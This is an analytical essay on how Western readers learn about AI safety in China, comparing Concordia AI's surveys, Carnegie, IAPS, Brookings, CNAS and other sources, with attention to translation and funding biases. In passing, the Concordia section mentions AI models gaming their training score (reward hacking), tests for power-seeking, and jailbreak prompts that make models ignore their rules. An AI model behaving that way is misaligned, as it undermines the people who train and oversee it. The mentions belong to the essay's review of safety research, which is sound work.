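# How Reports on AI Safety in China Reach Western Readers, and How Far They Can Be Trusted

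## What are these reports and who writes them?

Reports on AI safety in China are English-language studies, newsletters and dialogue papers about how Chinese officials, scientists and companies understand and respond to severe risks from artificial intelligence. The best-known ones come from think tanks, university groups and a social enterprise in Beijing. They are read mainly in the United States and Europe, by government staff, AI companies and foundations that fund work on AI risk. Most of these readers do not know Chinese, but the laws, technical standards and speeches that would answer their questions are mostly in Chinese. They therefore rely on a few intermediaries for information about China, and usually have to go to another intermediary for a second opinion.

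The intermediaries disagree about Chinese views of AI risk. Brian Tse, the founder of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, told the Singapore broadcaster CNA in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). He said the differences lie in how each side frames and ranks those risks. In the same month, the analyst Kyle Chan (2026) complained in *China is scared of AI* that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their concerns. The two claims conflict less than they first appear to, since Tse was talking about experts and Chan mostly about political leaders and company founders.

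Even specialists rely on the same few texts. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, looked for Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced AI systems. Its paper, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, started from three sets of English-language sources: Concordia's publications, a series by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and a book chapter by the legal scholar Angela Zhang. IAPS then ran its own searches in Chinese, which most readers of such papers cannot do.

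### The main producers

Four producers recur throughout the English-language debate.

| Producer | Location | Type of output | Main sources | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Beijing and Singapore | Surveys of the field, a newsletter, translations, risk tests of AI models | Chinese policy documents, technical papers, expert statements, its own work inside China | AI companies, governments, think tanks, media |
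| Carnegie's China AI Initiative | Washington | Articles and longer papers | Chinese-language documents, fieldwork, data | Policymakers and researchers outside China |
| Oxford-linked groups, chiefly the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford | Research papers with recommendations | Published US and Chinese governance documents | Governments, companies, organisers of dialogues |
| Brookings Institution with Tsinghua University | Washington and Beijing | Private meetings, followed by commentaries, public events and podcasts | Discussion among former officials and experts | Officials and policy specialists in both countries |

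Concordia is the clearest case of a bridging organisation, one that explains Chinese AI safety work to foreigners, and often foreign work to Chinese readers, while taking part in exchanges between them. Its main product is a survey first published in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where Tse handed it to other attendees. The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), lists more than a dozen organisations that Concordia had briefed on the first, including Google DeepMind and Brookings. Wagner and Lindblad announced the 2026 edition in July of that year in Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

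Sheehan co-directs the China AI Initiative at Carnegie and writes mostly about how China makes policy. His colleague Scott Singer wrote *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* with two outside researchers (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It examines the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that began work in February 2025 and that its Chinese backers present as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Oxford Martin group writes more for negotiators than for students of China. Its *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* contains separate recommendations for the two governments, industry consortia and the organisers of unofficial talks. Brookings (2025) is the transcript of a public event at which the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl described the dialogue on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua's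 Center for International Security and Strategy have convened since October 2019.

These organisations overlap a good deal. Kwan Yee Ng, a co-author of Concordia's survey, is also a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin group, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Tse is affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Ng and Singer both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of AI risks. None of this is improper, and some overlap is to be expected when so few people know both AI and Chinese politics. But when two of these organisations agree, it may be because colleagues have shared one reading of the evidence.

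Readers can compare these reports with the work of translators and critics. ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI. His readers vote on some of the texts he translates, an unusual but open way to select evidence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University publishes English versions of official documents. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, mixes interviews with its own analysis. In October 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argued that independent safety work in China has almost no money. It called this a plainer obstacle than two popular claims recognize, that China cares less about AI risk by nature and that China has lately been won over. Trivium China, a research firm, covers technology policy. Its analyst Kendra Schaefer argued in *China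 Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously and rejects only the premise that its own progress is the problem.

Two further think tanks approach China as a rival. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) publishes *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter by Alex Colville, who works from Chinese primary sources and looks for the strategic aims behind them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Red Lines* (2026), which opens with the judgement that advanced Chinese AI systems pose a serious and growing threat to US national security. Even if this claim about what Chinese systems can do is entirely right, it leaves open what Chinese officials think about catastrophic risk, so a reader cannot simply assume the truth lies midway between it and Concordia's survey.

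### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and the tracks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues follow the 2023 British summit in also including narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering. They exclude AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because they consider it narrow and low-risk, and they also exclude autonomous weapons. Their examples of frontier models in May 2024 included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which newer systems have since overtaken. Two reports from different years may therefore use the term for very different systems.

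Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm, either because people misuse an AI system or because they lose control of it and can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Both ideas appear in the joint declarations of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. According to Zhou and colleagues, the signatories named terrorists' use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and a loss of control that could lead to human extinction.

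Those scientists' meetings are Track 2 diplomacy, which IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* defines as non-governmental, informal and unofficial contact between private citizens or groups. Former officials often take part, but serving officials do not speak for their governments there. A Track 1.5 dialogue is also unofficial but includes some serving officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that at one such meeting in Beijing in August 2026, representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks met an American side that included the Asia Society. Track 1 is the official channel, which Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026 to reopen for AI.

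There are many unofficial dialogues, but few concern the risks discussed here. In their 2024 edition, Zhou and colleagues counted more than 40 US–China dialogues on all subjects. They counted eight China–Western dialogues on AI since 2022, two of them focused on frontier AI safety.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both protection from attackers and protection from accidents. An airport security check is *anquan jiancha*, and a safety belt on a plane is an *anquan dai*. Chinese speakers can normally tell from context which meaning is intended, but this is harder with *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), which can mean "AI safety" or "AI security".

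English-speaking specialists distinguish safety from security. Zhou and colleagues use "safety" to mean the prevention of broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse. Security concerns attacks on the systems themselves, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Where the Chinese term is ambiguous, Zhou and colleagues write "AI safety/security". Sheehan (2024) does the same in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, as does Ding.

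English-language sources sometimes describe the same Chinese document in different terms. In February 2024, a Chinese committee issued a technical document on testing generative AI services. CSET's English translation of the title includes the phrase "Basic Safety Requirements", while Concordia's survey describes the document as a standard on generative AI "security". A reader who saw both could reasonably conclude that China had issued two documents, one on safety and one on security.

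Sheehan notes that *anquan* also covers "content security", the control of politically sensitive material. The slash hides this meaning, which matters a great deal in China. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Colville objected to Carnegie's work on this point. Singer had read a December 2024 pledge by Chinese AI companies as evidence of a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards. Colville responded by citing official testing standards from March 2025, which ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories had helped to draft. The standards require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions that accompanied them classes efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as undermining national unity.

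Colville's evidence shows that a Chinese text about AI *anquan* can be largely about political control, so readers can't count every use of the word as a sign of worry about catastrophe. The companies may also have had other concerns in mind when they signed, and Colville grants that some of the 31 risks match international concerns.

### The Chinese bodies that recur

Four institutions appear repeatedly in these reports. All have some tie to the Party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs.

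- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and runs online censorship. Companies need its review before they offer generative AI products to the public, so it would probably be the body to block a dangerous model, as IAPS observes.
- TC260 is the cybersecurity committee within China's national standards body. It issued the February 2024 testing document and, in September of that year, a voluntary framework on AI risks that included loss of control.
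- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It tests AI models and manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a grouping of companies and research institutions.
- Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institution that builds models and publishes tests for them. One of these, SALAD-Bench, includes questions about biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

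A sentence that begins "China believes" may be based on a paper by think-tank researchers, a voluntary framework or a censor's binding rule, and these carry very different authority.

### Four questions to ask of any report

The same questions apply to the critics and to the bodies that favour dialogue: what did the authors read, how did they translate it, who paid them, and what could they lose?

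Reports differ most in how far an outsider can retrace the research. IAPS listed its Chinese search terms and search engines, so a Chinese speaker could repeat the searches and challenge the results. Zhou and colleagues published their database of technical papers and their inclusion rule, which admitted only research on frontier models and so left out many safety papers on smaller ones. Participants in private dialogues may learn things that no document contains, but readers have no comparable way to check what they report.

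Other Chinese terms besides *anquan* are also hard to translate. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean "general-purpose AI", which already exists, or "artificial general intelligence", which usually implies much more advanced AI. Slogans can be misread too. When Xi Jinping praised "open source and openness" in Shanghai in July 2026, newspapers took it as an endorsement of open-source AI models. Colville traced the four-character phrase to a 2017 policy document and argued that it covers sharing almost any useful technology, which would leave Beijing free to restrict its best models later. If a report prints the Chinese beside the English, other people can catch such problems.

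A reader needs to know about both the grants and the fees that a report's publisher receives. Concordia, for example, says that no government funds it and discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

What analysts stand to lose is harder to see, because disclosure pages don't list it. Access dependence is an analyst's reliance on visas, interviews, invitations or data that Chinese institutions can withdraw. Carnegie's fieldwork requires entry to China, and Brookings cannot hold its dialogue without a Chinese partner. Concordia has more at stake than either. Tse advises the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, the annual gathering in Shanghai, and is an expert member of the industry alliance, according to the event biography *AI Governance in Singapore*. CAICT manages that alliance, and Concordia's survey covers the work of both. Tse's roles give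 Concordia knowledge that an outsider would struggle to get, so Concordia has a reason to protect them. Analysts who specialise in the Chinese threat also have reputations and audiences to protect, though Beijing cannot take those away.

Much of the work by the four main producers is engagement-oriented, meaning that its writers favour dialogue with China on AI risk or take part in it. Writers who lean hawkish treat Chinese statements on AI safety mainly as tools of competition or influence. A motive to engage does not make a finding false. If Concordia reports that a standard mentions loss of control, readers can check the standard, whatever Tse hopes for from cooperation. Motive matters more for what a report includes and emphasises, which readers cannot check against a single document.

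It also helps to look for findings that an author had reason to leave out. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues wrote that China's top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety, without apparent focus on frontier risks. A later issue of *AI Safety in China* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. Neither finding helps the case that China is ready to cooperate on catastrophic risk. That makes both somewhat more credible, but not much more, because an organisation that depends on its credibility also benefits from reporting some inconvenient findings.

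## How did Western analysts read China's AI plans from 2017 to 2019?

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Western analysts of Chinese AI returned to it repeatedly over the next two years, usually reading it in English. Twelve days after the plan's release, the Washington think tank New America published a complete translation, now available as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Its translators were Rogier Creemers of Leiden, Graham Webster of Yale, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military. They published an analysis, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), on the same day, so many readers received the text and an interpretation together.

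The plan sets goals for three dates.

| Year | Standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
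| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

Little of the document is about safety. An early passage calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development and lists officials' concerns, including changes in employment, privacy violations and challenges to international relations. The State Council wanted regulators to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It also asked for research on civil and criminal liability, safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, and supervision of the design and use of algorithms. An obscure reference to "robot alienation" as an international problem that needs study is the closest these passages come to mentioning loss of control. Elsewhere the plan calls AI "irreplaceable" in maintaining social stability, partly because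 it can detect changes in the public's mood.

The translators rendered *anquan* inconsistently, as translators often do. They wrote "safe" in the early passage, "secure and controllable" in later ones, and "security" throughout the section on oversight. A reader who searched the English text for "safety" would miss that section. The translation of the title also varied. Webster changed "Next Generation" to "New Generation" in October 2018, and another English version, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), uses both on its first page.

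China made some progress towards the 2025 safety target. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released risk ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI, it rated one model as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The ratings are fair evidence that China can assess AI systems, but weaker evidence that it can control them, because companies sign up for the tests and CAICT anonymises most of the results.

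### A military plan or an economic one?

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) placed the plan within a military contest. She drew on publicly available Chinese media reports, government plans, technical papers, and articles by civilian and military scholars. She concluded that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected AI to transform war from today's "informatized" fighting to "intelligentized" fighting, in which AI would be critical to military power. The PLA could also use private companies' inventions under a policy called military-civil fusion. She urged the US military to recognise the PLA as a true peer competitor.

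In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding (2018), then at Oxford, called economic benefit the "primary, immediate driving force" behind China's AI plans. He drew on his own translations, published statistics and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. He also noted that much Chinese academic writing on military AI was abstract, and that most of it discussed or cited the work of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Kania likewise wrote that careful study of American projects had influenced the PLA's early thinking. Western analysts who read Chinese officers' writing on AI may therefore be reading, in part, a Chinese account of American plans.

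Ding's reading fits the plan itself better than Kania's. The plan sets numerical goals for industry but none for the military in any of its three stages. But the State Council also wanted AI "quickly embedded" in defence innovation, and the PLA would be unlikely to publish its own targets in a cabinet document about industry, so the lack of military targets is weak evidence against Kania.

Kania was also more careful than her title suggests. She noted that the PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy and that its officers probably disagreed. Her most testable claim was that the PLA could prove more willing than the United States to take humans "out of the loop", letting machines act without a human decision. Even this is hard to refute, because she said only that it "could" happen and armies rarely publish such details. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, conceded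 that it was difficult to evaluate how sophisticated Chinese systems were. In a later article she added that PLA authors used "intelligentisation" somewhat inconsistently, and that her own understanding of the term had changed since 2017. Open sources like those she used can show what officers hope for, but they are poorly suited to settling whether her prediction came true.

### How far behind was China?

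Ding wanted to test the popular belief that China was winning an AI race. His AI Potential Index estimates a country's share of the world's total AI capability, from 0 to 100, by averaging its shares of hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, for which Ding used mobile phone users as a stand-in (China had 20% of the world's total and the United States 5.5%). He calculated that data would have to matter over four times as much as each of the other factors for China to draw level, though his figures give a little over five times.

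Ding presented the index as a first estimate, and he later gave a reason to doubt its data measure. He told McKinsey that having the most phone users does not help a country build self-driving cars, because data is useful only for particular applications.

The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee was more optimistic about China, though as an investor in its AI sector he had a financial interest in its success. According to Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019), Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018) argued that Chinese entrepreneurs had used AI to make up for the lack of services such as easy credit checks. Lee and Matt Sheehan, now at Carnegie, argued in an essay that AI had entered an "age of implementation", which suited a country with many good researchers even if few were the world's best. Some researchers at Western laboratories agreed, telling Allen that others quickly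 replicate any breakthrough. Many of the people Allen consulted disagreed and expected the shortage of top talent to hold China back.

Allen had made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, attending conferences and meeting diplomats, heads of military AI laboratories, think-tank experts and executives. His central claim was that China's leaders considered AI critical to economic and military power. He wrote that they believed they had largely caught up in research and products but still saw serious weaknesses in talent, technical standards, software and chips. To show that they believed they had caught up, he relied on a Tsinghua University study, which described AI as a race of "two giants".

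The three reports give very different counts of AI workers. Kania cited LinkedIn data that gave the United States 850,000 filled positions and China 50,000. Ding used a count of about 78,700 American experts and 39,200 Chinese ones, while the Tsinghua study counted 28,536 and 18,232. China's workforce was therefore 6%, 50% or 64% of America's, depending on the source. LinkedIn presumably missed many Chinese engineers, but even the other two counts are too far apart to support a precise comparison.

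Allen's forecast was also conditional. He expected China, within five years, to secure a defensible advantage in many AI application markets and at least to narrow the gap in many kinds of chips, unless US policy changed greatly or China suffered a major economic crisis. US policy did change greatly in October 2022, when the US government imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so the forecast cannot be judged simply right or wrong.

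The rise of DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, is a better test of Ding and Lee. Ding had argued that local governments, companies and laboratories pursued their own interests in response to broad signals from Beijing, and he called it a myth that Chinese AI policy was monolithic and top-down. In November 2017 the science ministry had chosen Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms, but DeepSeek came from outside that group. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, a collection that includes analyses from 2025, describes the company as part of a heavily subsidised innovation corridor in Hangzhou. This fits Ding's account well, though with such subsidies a private company may still owe a good deal to the state.

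It is less clear whether Lee was right. According to Jamestown, outside assessments had identified DeepSeek as a sophisticated innovator well before its R1 model moved markets. A shortage of star researchers had therefore not kept China from being among the leaders in AI. But DeepSeek made its name by developing models, whereas Lee had expected China to excel at applying existing methods.

### Chinese views of the danger

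Ding also rejected the idea that there was little or no discussion of AI safety in China. His best evidence was a 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and scholars at CAICT, which called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. The book also presented leadership on AI ethics as a way for China to seize the strategic high ground. Advocates of dialogue and hawkish analysts could both have quoted the book accurately. Ding was right about the discussion, which has since led to official action, including CAICT's tests and the voluntary framework of 2024 that mentions loss of control.

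Ding started the ChinAI newsletter in 2018 to bring more of this discussion into English. He did so because Chinese experts could follow American debates but few Americans could follow Chinese ones, according to TechNode's *US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). In a year of translating, he found views that no state plan contained. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) pointed to Zhou Zhihua, the head of a leading laboratory at Nanjing University, who had argued that researchers should stay away from "strong AI", roughly AI with human-level general intelligence, even if it was possible. Later in 2019, Ding drew on more than 70 issues of the newsletter for a talk in London to effective altruists, whose movement has a strong interest in AI risk, according to the listing for *Re-deciphering China's AI Dream*.

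At a Beijing conference in July 2018, Allen heard Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, call for cooperation to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". One official privately told him of a fear that AI would make states more willing to attack, because they would risk fewer casualties. A scholar at a PLA think tank favoured something like arms control but doubted that anyone could monitor it.

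Allen compared these statements with what China did. In April 2018 China had supported a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless. That October Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese arms company, predicted that such weapons would be common by 2025. Hardly any weapon would meet China's definition, but under a looser one Zeng's prediction was already coming true, because the Chinese company Ziyan was selling an armed drone that it advertised as carrying out precision strikes autonomously. Allen did not conclude that the officials were insincere, since states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

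The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. The nonbinding principles called on developers to control risks and encouraged continued research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, subjects that the 2017 plan had barely touched. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) describes the academy as an implementing body for a municipal AI plan. Foreigners could fairly take the principles as a sign that prominent Chinese scientists cared about long-term risk, but they had less reason to treat the document as national policy.

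### Habits that later reports inherited

The 2017 plan received disproportionate attention in Western accounts because it was translated early. Triolo and Goodrich pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that Chinese companies had invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets". Beijing had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, but CSET's English version, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, includes an exchange-rate note from September 2022, about six years after the plan was issued. Anyone who knew only the 2017 plan could easily mistake it for the start of Chinese AI policy, which is another of the myths Ding listed.

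Analysts could also easily base predictions about China on its targets. At a Washington conference in late 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, noted the plan's goals and said that China might catch up within five years, the NZ Herald reported. A government's target is not evidence that it will succeed, though Schmidt may have had other reasons for his view.

Conference speeches have a different weakness, because the speakers choose what foreigners hear. Allen thanked Tsinghua University, a Foreign Ministry-linked institute and the PLA's Academy of Military Science, among others, for inviting him to events. He warned in a footnote that Fu Ying played "an important role in advancing Chinese interests" before American think tanks. His private meetings made him somewhat less dependent on set speeches, but he had promised several people anonymity, so readers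 cannot check what they told him.

The analysts also depended on one another. Kania helped translate the plan, wrote about the PLA and commented on Ding's report. Ding thanked Concordia's Brian Tse for his points on AI safety, and Allen thanked Kania and Ding for their translations. Ding and Allen also used the same statistic to support different claims. Ding reported that only three of the 3,462 researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions. He used the figure to show that China had little contact with Western discussions, and few signatures on a Western letter are good evidence of that. Allen cited it as a sign that Chinese researchers cared less about the issue. It is poor evidence for that claim, and Allen himself warned that the evidence was limited.

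Some of the Chinese evidence drew on American work. In September 2018 CAICT published a white paper that urged the Chinese government to avoid AI arms races between countries, and Allen cited it as a sign of Chinese concern. He disclosed in a footnote that the paper has a section summarising a report he had co-written at Harvard in 2017. CAICT may well have reached its view on arms races independently, but Chinese analysts were reading American work so closely that Western readers could not assume the two countries' experts had come to the same worry separately.

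## How does Concordia AI produce its picture of AI safety in China?

In October 2023 Concordia AI, then called Concordia Consulting, tried to survey the whole field of AI safety in China in a single report, whereas Ding had translated individual Chinese articles and Allen had reported what people told him on four trips. Concordia's report is about 160 pages long, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reproduces the executive summary. Concordia said it wanted to close a gap in foreigners' knowledge of Chinese thinking and action on AI safety.

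Concordia also felt an urgent need for an English-language survey because it wanted China to take part in the first AI Safety Summit. In a May 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia staff members Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse recalled that British experts and officials had spent the summer of 2023 debating whether to involve China in the summit.

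Later editions have also appeared close to diplomatic events. Zhou and colleagues published the second, a set of 107 slides, on 14 May 2024, the day American and Chinese officials were due to open their first talks on AI in Geneva. The third covers May 2024 to June 2025 and came out at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an issue of its newsletter. The fourth appeared with an interactive website on 14 July 2026, days before that year's WAIC. The timing makes sense for an organisation that wants negotiators to read its work, but it makes the choice of headline findings more important.

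The 2024 edition covers technical research, international governance, domestic governance, company practice, expert opinion and public opinion. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on that edition, Ng (2024) explained that Concordia sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to softer measures such as voluntary standards. When Concordia later reviewed the year 2024, it covered the same subjects except public opinion, where its evidence had been weakest.

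### Which papers count

The best-documented part of the survey is its database of technical papers. For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints released since April 2023 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It then kept only those about frontier models, which in practice meant large models and AI models for scientific research. For example, it kept a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI because they had attacked GPT-4V and Bard, two large American models, but it would have excluded a paper on defending a small image classifier against attack.

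Concordia also excluded most AI security topics, including the protection of model weights, data and buildings. It included work on the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and on whether models can resist adversarial attack. The survey leaves out autonomous weapons, so it does not address the military questions that Kania and Allen wrote about.

Next, Concordia sorted the papers under headings adapted from the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

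- Alignment covers work on controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial.
- Robustness means resilience to outside interference, such as "jailbreak" prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.
- Systemic safety covers wider risks, including cyberattacks and scientific misuse, and tools such as watermarks for AI-generated content.
- Monitoring includes tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

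Alignment was the most common heading, while interpretability was scarce. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that this was partly due to their own rule, because much interpretability work uses smaller models. A reader who saw only the chart could easily conclude that Chinese researchers neglected interpretability.

These headings also cover much more than catastrophic risk. Some of the papers address it directly. For example, a Tianjin University group tested models for "power-seeking", and Microsoft Research Asia worked with a Chinese university on the misuse of AI in chemistry. Others deal with watermarking, deepfake detection or teaching AI agents social norms. The total therefore measures safety research on large models, only part of it about catastrophic risk.

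### Why 13 groups became 11

Concordia used the same database to identify "key" research groups. It calls the last two or three people named on each paper "anchor authors" because they probably guided the research. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more papers. A laboratory with six professors who have anchored two papers each would therefore not qualify.

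The 2023 list had 13 groups. Concordia removed five that had published too little relevant work since then, and merged two Tsinghua groups because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work in both. It then added four, including ByteDance's Responsible AI team and a Tsinghua laboratory for language research, bringing the total to 11.

Zhou and colleagues attributed the fall to a much higher bar for inclusion, and wrote that their data showed more Chinese groups taking an interest in safety. The merger accounts for one of the two lost places. The totals for the two years cannot show whether the field grew or shrank, because Concordia changed the inclusion rule between them.

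Some entries on the list are only partly Chinese. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and Concordia noted that researchers based in the United States did ByteDance's relevant work. Both belong in a survey of Chinese research talent, but they are weaker evidence about institutions under Beijing's direction.

Concordia also tried to judge quality. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. Zhou and colleagues inferred from this that the groups' future safety research was likely to be good. The inference is rather weak, since a researcher can earn either honour for work unrelated to safety. They called the measures incomplete and lagging, and advised readers to judge the papers for themselves.

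### From six papers a month to nearly fifteen

The most quotable figure in the 2024 edition is the growth in papers, which Concordia counted at an average of six a month over seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six. Those averages imply roughly 130 papers in all.

Growth seems to have continued. In August 2025, Tse wrote in the *Time* article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that the volume of Chinese frontier safety papers had "more than doubled" in a year. That would mean more than 30 papers a month if the starting point was still about 15, but Tse gave only the ratio. In October 2026, ChinaTalk described technical safety research in China as still growing, despite the shortage of money for independent work.

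The increase is probably real, but it is hard to interpret because Concordia did not give a total for comparison, such as the number of all Chinese papers on large models. If that number also rose two and a half times between the two periods, safety's share of the work stayed the same. The increase may also partly reflect Concordia's inclusion rule. After the success of ChatGPT, many researchers moved from smaller models to large ones, so someone who had spent years testing small models for weaknesses could have entered the database in 2024 simply by testing a bigger one.

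The 2024 edition also lacks a comparison with other countries. Readers cannot tell whether fifteen papers a month was many or few beside American or British output, or whether China was catching up or falling further behind. The figure supports the narrower claim that by 2024 Chinese research on the safety of large models existed and was growing, which is enough to refute anyone who says that Chinese scientists ignore the subject.

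### The findings that flatter China least

The 2024 edition is much less encouraging about companies and state-backed laboratories. Zhou and colleagues examined what three developers had disclosed about new models and found efforts to make the models follow human intentions and to block toxic content, but no tests for more severe risks.

- Shanghai AI Lab claimed to have reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the score used to train it. Its technical report did not explain how the laboratory had measured success.
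- Zhipu AI's chief scientist said he was working on "superalignment", the problem of keeping very advanced AI in line with human values. The company had published no research on it.
- DeepSeek named alignment with human values as its ultimate aim, but its paper on the DeepSeek-V2 model did not discuss results on any safety benchmark.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, claimed that nearly 20% of its technical staff for large models worked on ethics. Zhou and colleagues said that outsiders could not currently verify this, but suggested it might show that Chinese companies had an incentive to improve their safety practices. It might equally show an incentive to talk about those practices, although Ant employees had also done much of the work on an international testing standard.

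The evidence on public opinion was even thinner. In six months Concordia had found one new relevant poll, by the state-backed news outlet *The Paper*, in which 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of them were under 35, and it was unclear what the pollsters had meant by "loss of control". Concordia warned that no poll it knew of had a fully representative sample, and marked its conclusions about the public with an asterisk.

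These admissions count in Concordia's favour, but the two-page executive summary leaves out the lack of severe-risk testing by developers and the poor quality of the polls. It does say that industry associations focused mainly on content and data security, and it gives the growth in papers near the top. An official who read only the summary would have come away with a more favourable view of China than one who read all 107 slides.

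### 31 results from 857 releases

The American research firm SemiAnalysis instead counted the safety results that companies had published for their own models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026) reports that the firm reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine had a result available at or before launch.

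Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic-language article on the same study, describes the method in more detail. The 857 releases consisted of 741 product models and 116 research models. Researchers searched model cards (documents that describe a model), launch notes and technical reports for a number or substantive conclusion about topics such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous abilities. They did not count general statements that a company had tested its model, and they did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions.

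This last rule lowers the percentage. If a developer released a model in eight sizes and published results only for the largest, SemiAnalysis would record one version with results and seven without. Companies also differ in how they name and divide their versions, and SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank them for safety. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, but the companies could have tested those models privately.

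Concordia's count and SemiAnalysis's can both be right because they measure different activities. Most of Concordia's key groups are in universities, and academics can publish dozens of papers on jailbreaks without any company testing its next product. The Tsinghua study of GPT-4V and Bard, for example, counts toward Concordia's total but not SemiAnalysis's. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that Chinese safety research has grown quickly while Chinese companies have disclosed very little.

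SemiAnalysis gave a percentage, whereas Concordia only counted papers, but neither gave a comparable figure for the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but the American percentage might still be low if every model in every size were counted. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 3.6% how far Chinese companies trail American ones.

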